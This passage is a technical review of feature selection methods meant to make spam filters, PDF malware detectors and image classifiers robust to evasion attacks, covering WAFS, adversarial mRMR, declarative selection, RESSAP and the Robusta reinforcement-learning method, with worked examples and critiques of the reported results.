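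Simulating the attacks adds more computation. In the spam experiment described below, the training set has about 1,250 spam emails, and cross-validation tests each of them once per candidate set. Choosing 50 words would therefore require almost 30 million simulated attacks. For a linear filter, each attack only requires sorting, which is fast, but for a curved boundary it requires a search from two starting points. The researchers also tuned the classifier's main setting over 21 values with another five-fold cross-validation. Repeating that tuning for every training run would bring the total number of training runs to about 12.6 million.

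Zhang and colleagues argue that the running time may not matter much, because feature selection usually happens offline. But before they could run WAFS, they had to cut a dictionary of more than 20,000 words to 500, using information gain. Information gain doesn't account for attacks, so if this step removed the most secure words, WAFS could not select them.

A greedy search also evaluates one addition at a time, so it can find a word that complements the words already chosen but can miss two features that are useless until both are present. Suppose half of a mail provider's users speak English and half speak French, and spam always arrives in the wrong language. The message's language alone gives 50% accuracy, and so does the user's language, but a model that can combine them gets 100%. Because neither feature helps on its own, the search instead adds any word that raises accuracy to 51%,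 and it has the same problem in the next round.

The attack term doesn't solve this. If the spammer could change neither feature, the pair would be a perfect defence, but adding just one of them would still improve neither accuracy nor security. (In this example he can simply translate the message, so the pair is accurate but easy to evade.)

Backward elimination starts with both features, and removing either lowers accuracy, so it would probably keep the pair. However, it takes more than five times as much computation. Floating search, a common fix for forward selection, checks after each addition whether removing an earlier feature would now help. This corrects choices that later become redundant, but it doesn't find the language pair, because neither feature is added in the first place. Searches that change several features at once can find such pairs, and in principle the reinforcement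 learning in Robusta can too.

### Results on spam and PDF malware

Zhang and colleagues tested forward selection on the TREC 2007 collection, which has 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam emails. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, and each feature recorded whether one of the 500 words was present. They repeated the experiment five times with 5,000 emails, half for training and half for testing.

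They compared WAFS with the same forward selection using accuracy alone, and attacked both filters with up to 20 word changes per email. One attacker knew the filter exactly, and the other trained a substitute on only 500 emails and transferred the attack. Both attackers used their whole budget to make the email look as legitimate as possible, whereas the attack inside the search stops at the boundary. They went further because an email that only just gets past the substitute will often fail against the real filter.

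The measure was the share of spam caught when the filter wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate mail. Without an attack, the ordinary method was sometimes slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Under attack, WAFS was significantly better against both attackers, whether the filter used 100, 200, 300 or 400 words. The paper plots these results without a table, so it is clearer that WAFS did better than by how much. With 20 changes, however, even the attacker with the substitute could get past the filter almost every time if he knew which words it used.

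The malware test used 5,591 legitimate and 5,993 malicious PDF files, with counts of 114 keywords as features. The classifier was a support vector machine with a curved boundary, and backward elimination selected the features, with λ set to 0.9. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords but remove none. Each of the ten repetitions used only 500 files for training and 500 for testing.

WAFS again did better on average under attack, with no significant loss of clean accuracy, but this result is weaker because the scores varied a lot between repetitions and only a few of the differences were significant against the attacker who knew the model. Against the attacker with a substitute model, WAFS was significantly better with 23, 46 and 68 features, except when the attacker could add at most about three keywords. The researchers do not report the same consistent advantage with 91 of the 114 features,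 perhaps because two methods that each drop only 23 features end up with similar sets.

WAFS improved security here mainly by choosing keywords that are more common in malicious files. An attacker who can only add keywords gains nothing from adding these, because they make the file more suspicious. Such an attacker could never evade a linear detector that gave every keyword a positive weight. Bao and colleagues similarly propose removing features that indicate harmless behaviour. Zhang and colleagues point out that a simple ranking could favour features with low values in legitimate files, without training a detector or simulating attacks. They did not test such a ranking, so nobody knows how much of the security gain it would keep.

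Both experiments compare WAFS only with ordinary feature selection, so they do not show whether it does better than training a model on all the features with a robust penalty, such as the ones Demontis and colleagues used on similar data. The attacks in the tests also resemble the attack in the search, which favours WAFS. A spammer who rewrites whole sentences, for instance, isn't trying to change as few words as possible. WAFS also needs a gradient, so Zhang and colleagues left decision trees, which many tabular AutoML tools rely on, for future work.

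### Selecting without retraining

Filter methods avoid most of the cost, because they score features without training the final model. A popular one is mRMR (minimum redundancy, maximum relevance), which adds the feature f with the highest value of

I(f; y) − the average of I(f; s) over the features s already chosen,

where y is the class label and I is mutual information. Suppose "remove" is already in the set. "Unsubscribe" has a relevance of 0.19 but shares 0.15 with "remove", so it scores 0.04. "Order" has a relevance of only 0.10 but shares just 0.02, so it scores 0.08 and gets in.

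Choosing 50 features out of 500 this way takes 23,775 mutual information calculations, the same as the number of candidate sets in the wrapper. But each calculation only requires counting how often values occur together in the table, without training a model.

Wu and Li (2018), in *Adversarial mRMR against Evasion Attacks*, add robustness under attack to this score. They tested their filter on spam and PDF malware against an attacker with perfect knowledge, and compared it with plain mRMR, an ordinary wrapper and WAFS. They report that the filter performed better under attack, with comparable clean accuracy and less computation than WAFS.

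It would be surprising if a filter beat a wrapper that attacks the actual model. A filter selects features before the final classifier exists, so it needs a proxy for how hard the classifier will be to evade, and Zhang and colleagues knew of no reliable one. Plain mRMR also seems a poor starting point against an attacker trying to make as few changes as possible, because it removes redundant words, and redundancy made the list of 12 suspicious words in the earlier example harder to evade than the list of four. The added robustness term therefore has to offset the robustness lost to the redundancy penalty.

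The method also assumes that the training data are clean, as does WAFS, whose attacker alters only test inputs. Liu and Ditzler (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against MRMR*, designed an attack that corrupts the training data to make ordinary mRMR select poor features.

Choosing features in the ordinary way and attacking only the finished models takes even less computation. In *Reliable Feature Selection for Adversarially Robust Cyber-Attack Detection*, Vitorino, Silva and colleagues (2024) ranked more than 80 features of network traffic by five standard methods, none of which accounts for attacks. They used the rankings to build two feature sets, one with only time-related features and one more specific. They trained four kinds of tree-based and boosted models on each set and attacked them with A2PM, the constraint-aware attack that Silva and colleagues later used in AURORA.

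They report large gains in robustness without more false alarms, but they credit the combination of better data, the chosen features and adversarial training, so the gains can't be attributed to feature selection alone. Testing two finalists can show which is more robust, but both will lack the robust features if the rankings have already dropped them.

### Stating requirements instead of weights

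WAFS requires the user to choose λ, which has no obvious meaning to a bank or a mail provider. In declarative feature selection, the user states requirements, and the software looks for any feature set that meets them. Neutatz, Biessmann and Abedjan built such a system in *Enforcing Constraints for Machine Learning Systems via Declarative Feature Selection* (2021). The user must set a minimum F1 score (a measure of accuracy that suits unequal classes) and a maximum search time, and can add requirements for the number of features, privacy, fairness between two groups, and safety against attack.

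The search scores each feature set by the sum of its squared shortfalls from the required minimums, and minimises that score. If a bank requires an F1 of 0.80 and a safety of 0.90, a set with 0.75 and 0.80 scores 0.05² + 0.10² = 0.0125. A set with 0.95 and 0.80 scores 0.10² = 0.01, and so does one with 0.70 and 0.90. An F1 above the minimum does not improve the score. Once a set meets every requirement, the user can let the search continue and maximise F1.

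Safety is defined as

1 − (F1 on the original test data − F1 on the attacked test data).

On its own, this measure has the same flaw as Meymani and Razavi-Far's mitigation score, because a model that ignores its inputs gets a perfect 1. The minimum F1 rules out such a model. Together, the bank's two requirements guarantee an F1 of at least 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 under the attack used in the test.

That attack is HopSkipJump, which needs only the model's predictions and therefore works on decision trees too. It also produced impossible rows in Silva and colleagues' experiment. Neutatz and colleagues do not restrict it to possible rows and state no limit on the size of the change. A feature set can therefore fail because of impossible inputs. It can also pass because HopSkipJump missed a change that another attack would have found.

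They compared 16 search strategies on 19 datasets, with 281 to almost 1.6 million rows and 11 to 2,075 features. For each scenario, they drew requirements at random, along with one of three models (logistic regression, naive Bayes or a decision tree), and gave each search between ten seconds and three hours. The version that also tuned the models had 3,318 scenarios. The table gives the share of scenarios each strategy solved, counting only those that at least one strategy could solve.

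| Strategy | All scenarios | With a safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every feature | 21% | 0% |
| Backward elimination | 28% | 0% |
| Genetic search (NSGA-II) | 49% | 17% |
| Try every subset | 55% | 50% |
| Forward selection | 58% | 67% |
| Floating forward selection | 59% | 83% |
| Best ranking (FCBF) | 60% | 17% |

FCBF ranks features by their correlation with the label and with each other, and the software then searches for the best number to keep. With unlimited time, trying every subset would find a workable set if one existed, but with at most three hours it failed in 45% of these scenarios. Forward selection did well because most requirements favour small sets, which it reaches first. Backward elimination often ran out of time while still working through large sets. If a search for robust features has a deadline, forward selection's weakness with pairs of features may matter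 less than its speed.

The safety column is much less reliable than the other one. Every figure in it is a multiple of one-sixth, so it probably rests on about six scenarios, and 83% would then mean five out of six. Neutatz and colleagues conclude that rankings designed for accuracy work well for safety, but this is hard to reconcile with the column, where most rankings solved either none of the scenarios or one in six. Their evidence comes mostly from a single dataset of personal incomes, where ranking features by variance met the safety requirements fastest.

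They argue that small sets have an advantage because extra features give an attacker more to manipulate. Vitorino and colleagues warn that a model with very few features may instead be more susceptible to small changes. As with the earlier dispute over feature counts, either can be right depending on how one measures the attack.

No strategy was best everywhere, so Neutatz and colleagues trained a program to predict which one would work, based on the size of the dataset, the model, the requirements and a quick test on 100 rows. The strategies it chose solved 70% of the scenarios. Running five strategies in parallel solved 94%, but took up to five times as much computation. In 14% of the scenarios that no strategy solved, a search through every subset finished, which proves that no set of features could have met the requirements in those scenarios.

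Features that are robust with one model are not always robust with another. The researchers took feature sets that met a safety requirement with logistic regression and trained other models on them. The safety requirement still held in 88% of cases with a support vector machine, 67% with naive Bayes and 63% with a decision tree. The accuracy requirement held in 85% to 93% of cases. An AutoML tool that chooses features with a fast model and then switches to a better one would have to repeat the attack after the switch.

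### A random ensemble of feature sets

The methods so far all end with one set of features. In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) keep many sets and choose among them at random for each input. They assume an attacker who can send the model any number of inputs and see only its answers, but who wants to send few because repeated attempts may expose him.

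The method, RESSAP, starts with a trained model and scores each feature twice. Importance is the drop in accuracy from shuffling the feature's values. For sensitivity, RESSAP adds a little random noise to the feature and records how much accuracy changes. It converts both into shares of the total over all features and combines them:

resilience = share of importance + (1 − share of sensitivity).

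RESSAP then builds feature sets of increasing size from the top of these rankings, half of them by resilience, a quarter by importance and a quarter by lack of sensitivity. It trains one model on each set, with noise added to the data. For each new input, it adds up the probabilities from about a third of the models.

This takes very little computation. The scoring needs no retraining, and the researchers trained only as many models as there were features. For the 500-word spam filter, that would be 500 models, compared with 118,875 for WAFS.

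However, the resilience score can rank a useless feature above a useful one. A useless feature has no importance and no sensitivity, so it scores 0 + 1 = 1, which is also the average over all features. A feature with 30% of the importance and 35% of the sensitivity scores only 0.95, so RESSAP ranks it lower. The ranking by lack of sensitivity is worse because it puts useless features first. Small random noise is also a poor substitute for an attack, especially when RESSAP adds it to one feature at a time.

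The test used 600 synthetic rows with 10 features, labelled by whether a row's Euclidean length was above the median. The attack, multi-line search, looks for the boundary along several directions by repeatedly halving the distance.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 94.2% | 100% |
| RESSAP | 96.5% | 32.5% |
| Without choosing models at random | 96.5% | 35.6% |
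| Without added noise | 97.2% | 36.8% |
| Without feature selection | 91.7% | 51.5% |

Feature selection made the largest difference, despite the odd score. Choosing models at random lowered the success rate by only about three percentage points. The attack needed more queries against RESSAP than against the support vector machine in 78% of cases. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues acknowledge that they used only synthetic data and did not compare RESSAP with other defences.

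They also used an attack that was not designed for a model with random answers. Halving the distance works only if each answer is reliable, and one inconsistent answer near the boundary can misdirect the rest of the search. An adaptive attacker could send each query several times and use the majority answer. Randomness can even help a spammer who sends the same email more than once. If an altered email gets past 30% of the random choices of models, sending it five times gives him an 83% chance of delivering at least one copy.

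## Robusta: feature selection by reinforcement learning

Robusta adds features one at a time, like forward selection, but it uses a learning program, called the agent, to decide where to look for the next feature instead of testing every remaining one. In reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and it gradually learns which actions bring the most total reward. An episode is one run from an empty feature set to a finished one. Because the agent tries to maximise the total reward for the episode, it can add a feature that lowers the score for now if it has learned that better sets tend to follow.

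### Six queues

Wang and colleagues rank the features in six queues, and each action adds the top feature from one queue to the set, so there are always six actions, however many features the dataset has. One action per feature would have meant 54 actions on Spambase and 784 on MNIST, which they considered too many to learn.

Three of the queues rank features by how well they predict the label. One uses mutual information, and another uses tree importance, which measures how much a feature contributes to the decisions of an ensemble of decision trees. The third uses the F score, which compares the gap between a feature's class averages with its spread within each class.

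The other three queues average each of these scores with a robustness score based on Integrated Gradients, a method explained below.

Anyone rebuilding Robusta should check the order of the F queue. The paper normalises the F value and subtracts it from 1, but the cited software library computes the standard F statistic, for which a higher value already means a better feature. The subtraction would therefore put the worst features first.

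The queues also limit which sets the agent can build, because it can't reach a feature near the bottom of all six queues without first taking everything above it in one of them. In the earlier example of English and French spam, mutual information and the F score would both rank the message's language and the user's language near the bottom. Tree importance might rank them higher, since a tree can combine them.

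### State, reward and learning

After each addition, Robusta trains a small neural network (one hidden layer of 300 units) on the selected features. It measures the network's natural error on clean validation data and its error on copies of that data with added Gaussian noise. The loss L is the sum of the two errors.

The state includes how good the current feature set is, how often the agent has used each queue, and the score of the feature at the top of each queue. The agent's network takes 15 numbers as input. Twelve of these are the queue counts and top scores, and the other three are presumably L and its two parts.

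The reward is zero until the episode ends. Then it is

R = 1 − L,

which the software multiplies by 100.

The agent stores what it has learned in a second small network, the Q-network. Q(s, a) is its estimate of the total reward still to come if it takes action a in state s and chooses well afterwards. After an action that brings reward r and leads to state s′, the software computes a target and moves the network's weights θ to bring the estimate closer to it:

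target = r + γ · max over a′ of Q_old(s′, a′)

θ ← θ − α · gradient of (target − Q(s, a))².

The discount factor γ sets how much a reward loses value for each step of delay, and Wang and colleagues use γ = 1, so it loses none. The learning rate α is 0.01. Q_old is a copy of the network that the software refreshes every 1,000 steps, so the target doesn't move with every update. If s′ ends the episode, the target is just r. (The paper prints a plus sign in the second line, which would increase the error. It calls the step gradient descent, so the minus sign must be what was meant.)

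The agent trains for 4,000 steps. After the first 100, it learns from batches of 64 past steps. To keep exploring, it picks a random queue often at first and 10% of the time later. The whole search took one to four hours on a single desktop machine.

Robusta's queues save training runs only when the dataset has many features. Each step of the search trains a network, so a full search takes about 4,000 training runs. On Spambase, a complete forward selection takes fewer, at most 1,485. On MNIST, where Robusta selected 71 pixels, forward selection to the same size would take 53,179.

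### Stopping and removing features

Number the states in an episode by how many features the agent has added, and let L(t) be the loss after t features. The episode ends at state t + 1 if

L(t + 5) − L(t) ≥ 0.

The software therefore has to compute later states and then discard them. The formula compares only the losses at the start and end of the stretch. If the loss falls from 0.30 to 0.20 but is back at 0.31 by the fifth step, the episode still ends at state t + 1, and the final reward is not based on the good feature set in the middle.

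Robusta also removes harmful features. If a new feature makes the set much worse, the software deletes it from the queues and puts the agent back in the previous state. The printed condition for removing the feature added at step t is

L(t − 1) − L(t) ≥ 0.05.

The left side is positive when the feature has lowered the loss, so this rule would delete the most helpful features and keep the harmful ones. Wang and colleagues describe the rule as a way to eliminate irrelevant and non-robust features, so the two terms appear to be swapped. The condition should be L(t) − L(t − 1) ≥ 0.05.

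On average the agent dropped 66.6% of the features on Spambase, but only 2.4% on Isolet (recordings of spoken letters), 0.2% on MNIST and 4.5% on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues say the Spambase figure is high because most of its features are non-robust. The number of classes may matter too. A spam filter with no features can let everything through, which gives it a natural error of 39.4% and no error under noise. If the first word added cuts natural error to 30% but adds 15% error under noise, the loss rises from 0.394 to 0.45, so the agent deletes the word. On MNIST, which has ten classes, a model with no features has a loss of about 0.9, and adding almost any pixel lowers it.

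### An episode, step by step

An agent that gets no reward until the end learns slowly, because it can't tell which of its actions helped. Reward shaping adds a reward at every step. Wang and colleagues use

shaping reward = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ(s) = 1 − L in state s.

With γ = 1, this is the change in 1 − L. The table shows an invented episode on the spam data, where IG stands for Integrated Gradients.

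| Queue | Word | Natural error | Error under noise | 1 − L | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 | |
| Mutual information | "remove" | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.68 | +0.07 |
| F score | "george" | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.60 | deleted |
| Tree + IG | "free" | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.70 | +0.02 |
| Mutual information + IG | "order" | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.76 | +0.06 |

"George" gives a large gain in natural error but raises the loss from 0.32 to 0.40, so the software deletes it and the agent continues from "remove". After "order", the agent adds four more words, and the loss rises to 0.31. This is no better than the 0.30 after "free", five additions earlier, so the episode ends at "order" with a final reward of 0.76.

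The last action earns 0.76 + 0.06 = 0.82, which becomes the target for Q. Once the network has learned this value, the target for adding "free" is 0.02 + 0.82 = 0.84, and the target for adding "remove" is 0.07 + 0.84 = 0.91. The target for the first choice therefore includes the reward earned at the end.

The shaping rewards add up to

(0.68 − 0.61) + (0.70 − 0.68) + (0.76 − 0.70) = 0.76 − 0.61 = 0.15.

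All the intermediate values cancel, so the total for the episode is 0.76 + 0.15 = 0.91, or 2 × 0.76 − 0.61. Any episode that ends with reward R earns 2R − 0.61 in total. If the first word had raised 1 − L to 0.71 but the episode had ended at 0.72, the total would have been only 0.83. Doubling every final reward and subtracting the same number doesn't change which is largest, so the best policy (the rule for choosing actions) is the same with and without shaping.

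The paper's theorem assumes that the shaping rewards add up to exactly R, and Wang and colleagues summarize it in their slides as "r' + r = 2*r". That is true only if Φ starts at 0. Φ starts at 0.61 in the example, but the conclusion still holds because every episode starts from the same empty set.

### When shaping would change the policy

The idea comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which showed that adding the difference in any "potential" Φ between two states to the reward preserves the best policy. Wang and colleagues cite this as a second proof. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that, for tasks that end, Φ must also be zero in every final state. Otherwise the last potential never cancels and can favour the wrong ending.

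Robusta's final potential is nonzero, which is harmless only because it equals the final reward. If the potential Φ were clean accuracy instead, the agent would earn 1.50 for a set with a final reward of 0.70 and clean accuracy of 0.80, and 1.63 for a set with 0.68 and 0.95, both minus the same constant. It would therefore learn to prefer the second set, even though its final reward is lower.

Two of Wang and colleagues' practical tips can also break the cancellation. If the agent keeps using a single queue, they suggest multiplying the shaping reward by the logarithm of the number of features chosen so far. They also suggest capping large changes in either error. With either tip, the same final set can earn different total rewards depending on the order of its features. They warn that both tips may invalidate the theorem. If an agent improves only accuracy or only robustness, they prefer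 to reweight the two errors by hand, although they call the framework fully automated.

A discount factor below 1 wouldn't break the result here, because the shaped total would be (1 + γ) times the unshaped one, minus the same constant. It would, however, make the agent favour small sets simply because they take fewer steps. With γ = 0.9, a set that scores 0.80 after ten additions is worth 0.80 × 0.9⁹ = 0.31 at the start, while one that scores 0.70 after three is worth 0.57.

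Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the classical guarantee also requires a potential that doesn't change over time. Robusta gets its potential by training a network, and two training runs on the same features can give slightly different losses. The values still cancel within an episode, as long as the software measures each state once and stores the result.

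The theorem matters less in practice than it might seem, because Wang and colleagues keep the best feature set the agent found at any time during training, rather than the set the trained agent would choose. The policy therefore only has to lead the search to good feature sets.

### Integrated Gradients as a robustness score

None of the three ordinary scores accounts for attacks. When Wang and colleagues added MNIST pixels in the order given by existing scores, accuracy rose and robustness fell. They adapted a score from research on explaining neural networks to measure how much each feature helps an attacker.

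Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced Integrated Gradients to divide a change in a network's output among its input features. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the input x and adds up the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where α now marks the position on the line. The gradient at the end point alone can mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, as if x had no effect, but Integrated Gradients credits x with the full rise of 1. In general the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

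Robusta uses the line between a clean input and an attacked copy of it, so the attributions add up to the change in score that the attack caused. For the toy spam filter from the first section, FGSM lowered the score by 0.85. The filter is linear, so each word's attribution is its weight times its change, which gives 0.30 for "remove", 0.15 for "order" and 0.40 for "george". Robusta averages the attributions over all inputs, normalises them and subtracts them from 1, so that a high score means a robust feature. Then it averages the result with one of the ordinary scores.

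The table below uses invented mutual information values, scaled so that the best is 1, and normalises the attributions by dividing by the largest.

| Word | Mutual information | Attribution | Robustness score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "remove" | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| "george" | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| "order" | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| A word the filter ignores | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

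Mutual information alone ranks "george" second. The average moves it below "order", as intended, but also below a word that has no effect on the filter. A useless feature gets a perfect robustness score because changing it has no effect. RESSAP's resilience score had the same problem. It does less harm in Robusta, because the software retrains the network after adding each feature and can detect that the word brought no improvement.

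### The link to adversarial training

Wang and colleagues justify the score with a theorem by Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*. Let ℓ be the loss on one input, let x′ now stand for an altered copy of x, and let ‖IG‖₁ be the sum of the absolute attributions when Integrated Gradients divides up the change in ℓ between x and x′. Then

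ℓ(x) + max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁ = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ).

Adversarial training minimises the right side. For models that meet the theorem's conditions, penalising large attributions during ordinary training is therefore equivalent to adversarial training.

The toy filter meets them if it uses the logistic loss. The attack raises the spam email's loss from 0.474 to 0.883. The attributions of this increase are 0.144 for "remove", 0.072 for "order" and 0.193 for "george", which add up to the full increase of 0.409. Taking absolute values changes nothing, because the worst attack moves every word in the harmful direction and so no attribution is negative. No other allowed change gives a larger sum, because the loss is convex and rises more steeply as the attack gets larger.

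Wang and colleagues restate the theorem as requiring only a convex loss function, but Chalasani and colleagues require the loss to be a convex, non-decreasing function of −y(w · x), where y is the label (+1 or −1). This limits the theorem to models with one layer. Robusta's network has two layers, and the logistic loss of such a network is generally not a convex function of its inputs.

The equation can fail. Two layers are enough to compute absolute values, so suppose the loss near some input is 1 + |x₁| − |x₂|, with both features at 0 and a budget of 0.1. The worst attack changes only x₁ and raises the loss to 1.1. But if both features change by 0.1, their attributions are +0.1 and −0.1. The absolute values add up to 0.2, so the left side of the equation is 1.2.

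Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) prove a version that holds for any network in *Robust Attribution Regularization*. It uses the plain sum of the attributions instead of the sum of their absolute values, and follows directly from completeness. Since taking absolute values cannot make the sum smaller, Chalasani and colleagues' left side is never below the worst-case loss, even in a deep network. Minimising it would still limit the damage an attacker can do, but it can be far above the worst-case loss.

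The theorem covers the attributions of the loss under the worst change to each input, summed over all features. Robusta doesn't minimise this sum. It computes attributions of the network's output under one particular attack, averages them over inputs with their signs kept, and ranks features by the result. The theorem doesn't imply that dropping the feature with the largest attribution and retraining will make the model more robust.

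The ranking can also go out of date during the search. Recomputing attributions at each step would be slow, so Wang and colleagues compute them once, on a network trained with all the features, and reuse them throughout. They defend this by showing that MNIST networks with different weights, under different attacks, gave similar attribution maps. This suggests that retraining on the same features makes little difference, but the search changes the features. Suppose ten words always occur together and the full filter gives each a weight of 1. An attack with a budget of 0.05 then gives each word an attribution of only 0.05, so all ten look robust. If the search keeps just one of them, the retrained filter may give it a weight of 10. Its attribution would then be 0.50, but the search would still treat it as robust because it uses the cached value of 0.05.

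### The test on MNIST

Wang and colleagues tested the score by undoing part of an attack. They trained two networks on MNIST, computed adversarial examples on one and used them to attack the other. Then they ranked the 784 pixels by average attribution and restored the highest-ranked ones to their original values.

| Pixels restored | Adversarial examples classified correctly again |
|---|---|
| 40 with the highest attributions | about 90% |
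| 40 at random | about 50% |
| 40 with the lowest attributions | none |

The attributions clearly find pixels that the attack depends on. They are averages, so the 40 pixels, 5% of the image, were the same for every example, and they repaired nearly all the examples. But random pixels are an easy comparison, since many MNIST pixels are near the edge and nearly always blank. Wang and colleagues didn't try the 40 pixels with the highest tree importance or mutual information, which might have done just as well.

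The 50% figure is surprisingly high. If the network is roughly linear around these images, restoring a random 5% of pixels undoes about 5% of the attack on average. Half of the adversarial examples must then have been only just across the decision boundary, so that a small change could move them back.

The experiment also restores pixels to their original values, which removes the attack on them without losing any information. Feature selection deletes pixels, so the network loses their information and, after retraining, may rely on others that are just as easy to attack.

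Wang and colleagues also report how often the agent used each queue, in one episode per dataset.

| Queue | Spambase | Isolet | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Tree importance | 0 | 28 | 20 | 1 |
| F score | 2 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Mutual information + IG | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Tree importance + IG | 2 | 3 | 49 | 3 |
| F score + IG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

On MNIST, 69% of the actions used a queue with the robustness score, but on Isolet only 12% did. The researchers see the differences as evidence that the agent finds a suitable mix of queues for each dataset. That may be right, but they didn't run Robusta without the Integrated Gradients queues or with an agent that picks queues at random, so we don't know how much the score and the learning each contribute.

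### What the reward measures

Wang and colleagues say that Robusta directly optimises a variation of the 0-1 robust loss, which earlier work had considered intractable. Robusta does count errors directly, so it can work with any type of model. But it doesn't find the worst allowed change to each input, the step that had made the loss intractable. Its reward averages over random noise instead, so the search can choose the more fragile set of features, as the imaginary filter with a hundred weak features showed.

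Wang and colleagues take their noise level σ from the method of Ford and colleagues, who look for the σ at which a model gets a chosen share μ of noisy copies wrong. Ford and colleagues use this σ to measure robustness, with a higher σ meaning a more robust model. If Robusta looked for a new σ for every feature set and then measured the error, it would get μ each time and couldn't use the error to compare the sets. It therefore has to set σ using a reference model and keep it fixed. The appendix describes a noisy validation set made for the search, but the paper doesn't give μ or name the reference model, so anyone rebuilding Robusta has to choose both.

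To save time, Robusta keeps only the noisy copies that earlier models got wrong. This makes the test a little more like a transfer attack, since it checks whether changes that fooled other models also fool the new one. But 1 − L is no longer an accuracy, because the natural error is a share of the inputs, while the noise error is a share of the copies kept, and some inputs have more of those than others. If a filter gets four out of ten emails wrong, and is also fooled by 80 of the 100 copies kept, all 80 made from the other six emails, then L = 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 and the reward is −0.2.

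The attack budget ε is also missing from the formula, although it remains in the loss's name. Wang and colleagues tested MNIST with budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but the reward is defined the same way for all three, even though the best feature set may depend on the size of the budget.

The reward could easily use a real attack. A 20-step PGD attack takes 20 passes over the validation data, and Wang and colleagues trained their final networks for 10 to 30 passes over the training data, so the attack would take computation of the same order as that training. They chose noise because it isn't tied to a particular attack and doesn't need gradients. The rest of the framework works with any reward that software can compute from a trained model. *A Multi-Component Reward Function with Policy Gradient for Automated Feature Selection* (2025), for example, rewards predictive performance and subtracts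 penalties for biased features. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026), a selection method that doesn't use an agent, defines sensitivity as the worst case, the largest increase in loss that any change within the budget can cause, and approximates it with the gradient.

Noise was still a usable guide in Wang and colleagues' own experiments. Accuracy on attacked test data, which they recorded during the search but didn't use in the reward, improved as training went on. Clean accuracy improved too, so part of the gain may come from models that were better overall.

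## Robusta's robustness gains and accuracy losses

Wang and colleagues tested Robusta on Spambase, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Isolet, which has 617 measurements of each spoken letter. Individual pixels mean little in CIFAR-10 because an object can appear anywhere in a photograph. They therefore ran each photograph through two ResNet-18 deep networks, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, and used values from inside the networks as features.

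Robusta was compared with four other feature selection methods: the LASSO, ranking by mutual information, stable selection, and the concrete autoencoder, which trains a neural network to reconstruct the whole input from a few features and keeps those features. None of them takes attacks into account.

The researchers ran each method three times and kept the best features it found. They then trained a small network on those features three times, using the same kind of network as in the search, and averaged the results. For Spambase and CIFAR-10, they used an attack budget of 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. That budget did little damage on Isolet and MNIST, so they used 0.1 on Isolet and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on MNIST.

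### Accuracy with and without an attack

In each cell, the first number is clean accuracy and the second is accuracy under PGD, both in percent. Stable selection had not finished on MNIST or CIFAR-10 after 12 hours.

| Dataset and budget | Stable selection | Mutual information | LASSO | Concrete autoencoder | Robusta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase, 8/255 | 91.7 / 18.10 | 85.10 / 14.03 | 80.06 / 55.36 | 80.36 / 49.73 | 77.27 / 68.03 |
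| Isolet, 0.1 | 91.7 / 25.98 | 59.50 / 23.28 | 76.65 / 42.74 | 81.54 / 24.13 | 81.99 / 48.02 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | – | 55.02 / 27.56 | 94.55 / 77.82 | 97.21 / 77.93 | 95.76 / 83.19 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | – | 54.65 / 16.44 | 94.54 / 38.27 | 97.24 / 27.10 | 95.71 / 44.87 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | – | 54.60 / 10.56 | 94.58 / 14.14 | 97.22 / 4.67 | 95.68 / 18.11 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | – | 94.13 / 1.86 | 94.43 / 7.25 | 94.44 / 14.29 | 90.92 / 36.74 |

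Robusta has the highest accuracy under attack in every row. The "up to 22%" in the paper's abstract refers to CIFAR-10, where Robusta leads the concrete autoencoder by 22.45 percentage points. Robusta leads the next most robust method by 12.67 points on Spambase and by between 4 and 7 points in the other tests.

Robusta also came first under FGSM, which Wang and colleagues used to test every method except stable selection. On CIFAR-10, its lead under FGSM was 6.77 points (63.20% against 56.43%), less than a third of its lead under PGD, so the size of its lead depends a lot on the choice of attack.

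Robusta's most favourable results are on Isolet and MNIST. It beats the LASSO on both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack in all four tests, and on Isolet it also beats the autoencoder on both measures. But under attack with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, Robusta's network classifies only 18% of the digits correctly, when guessing would get about 10%.

Robusta loses a lot of accuracy on Spambase. With the features it selects, the filter has a clean accuracy of 77.27%, so it misclassifies about 227 of every 1,000 unaltered emails, compared with 83 for stable selection and about 70 for a typical classifier on this dataset. Few mail providers would accept an error rate about three times the usual one, although Wang and colleagues conclude that their gains don't significantly degrade performance.

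A filter that lets every email through is correct about 60.6% of the time, with or without an attack. Under attack, all four rival methods do worse than that, and only Robusta does better, by about seven points.

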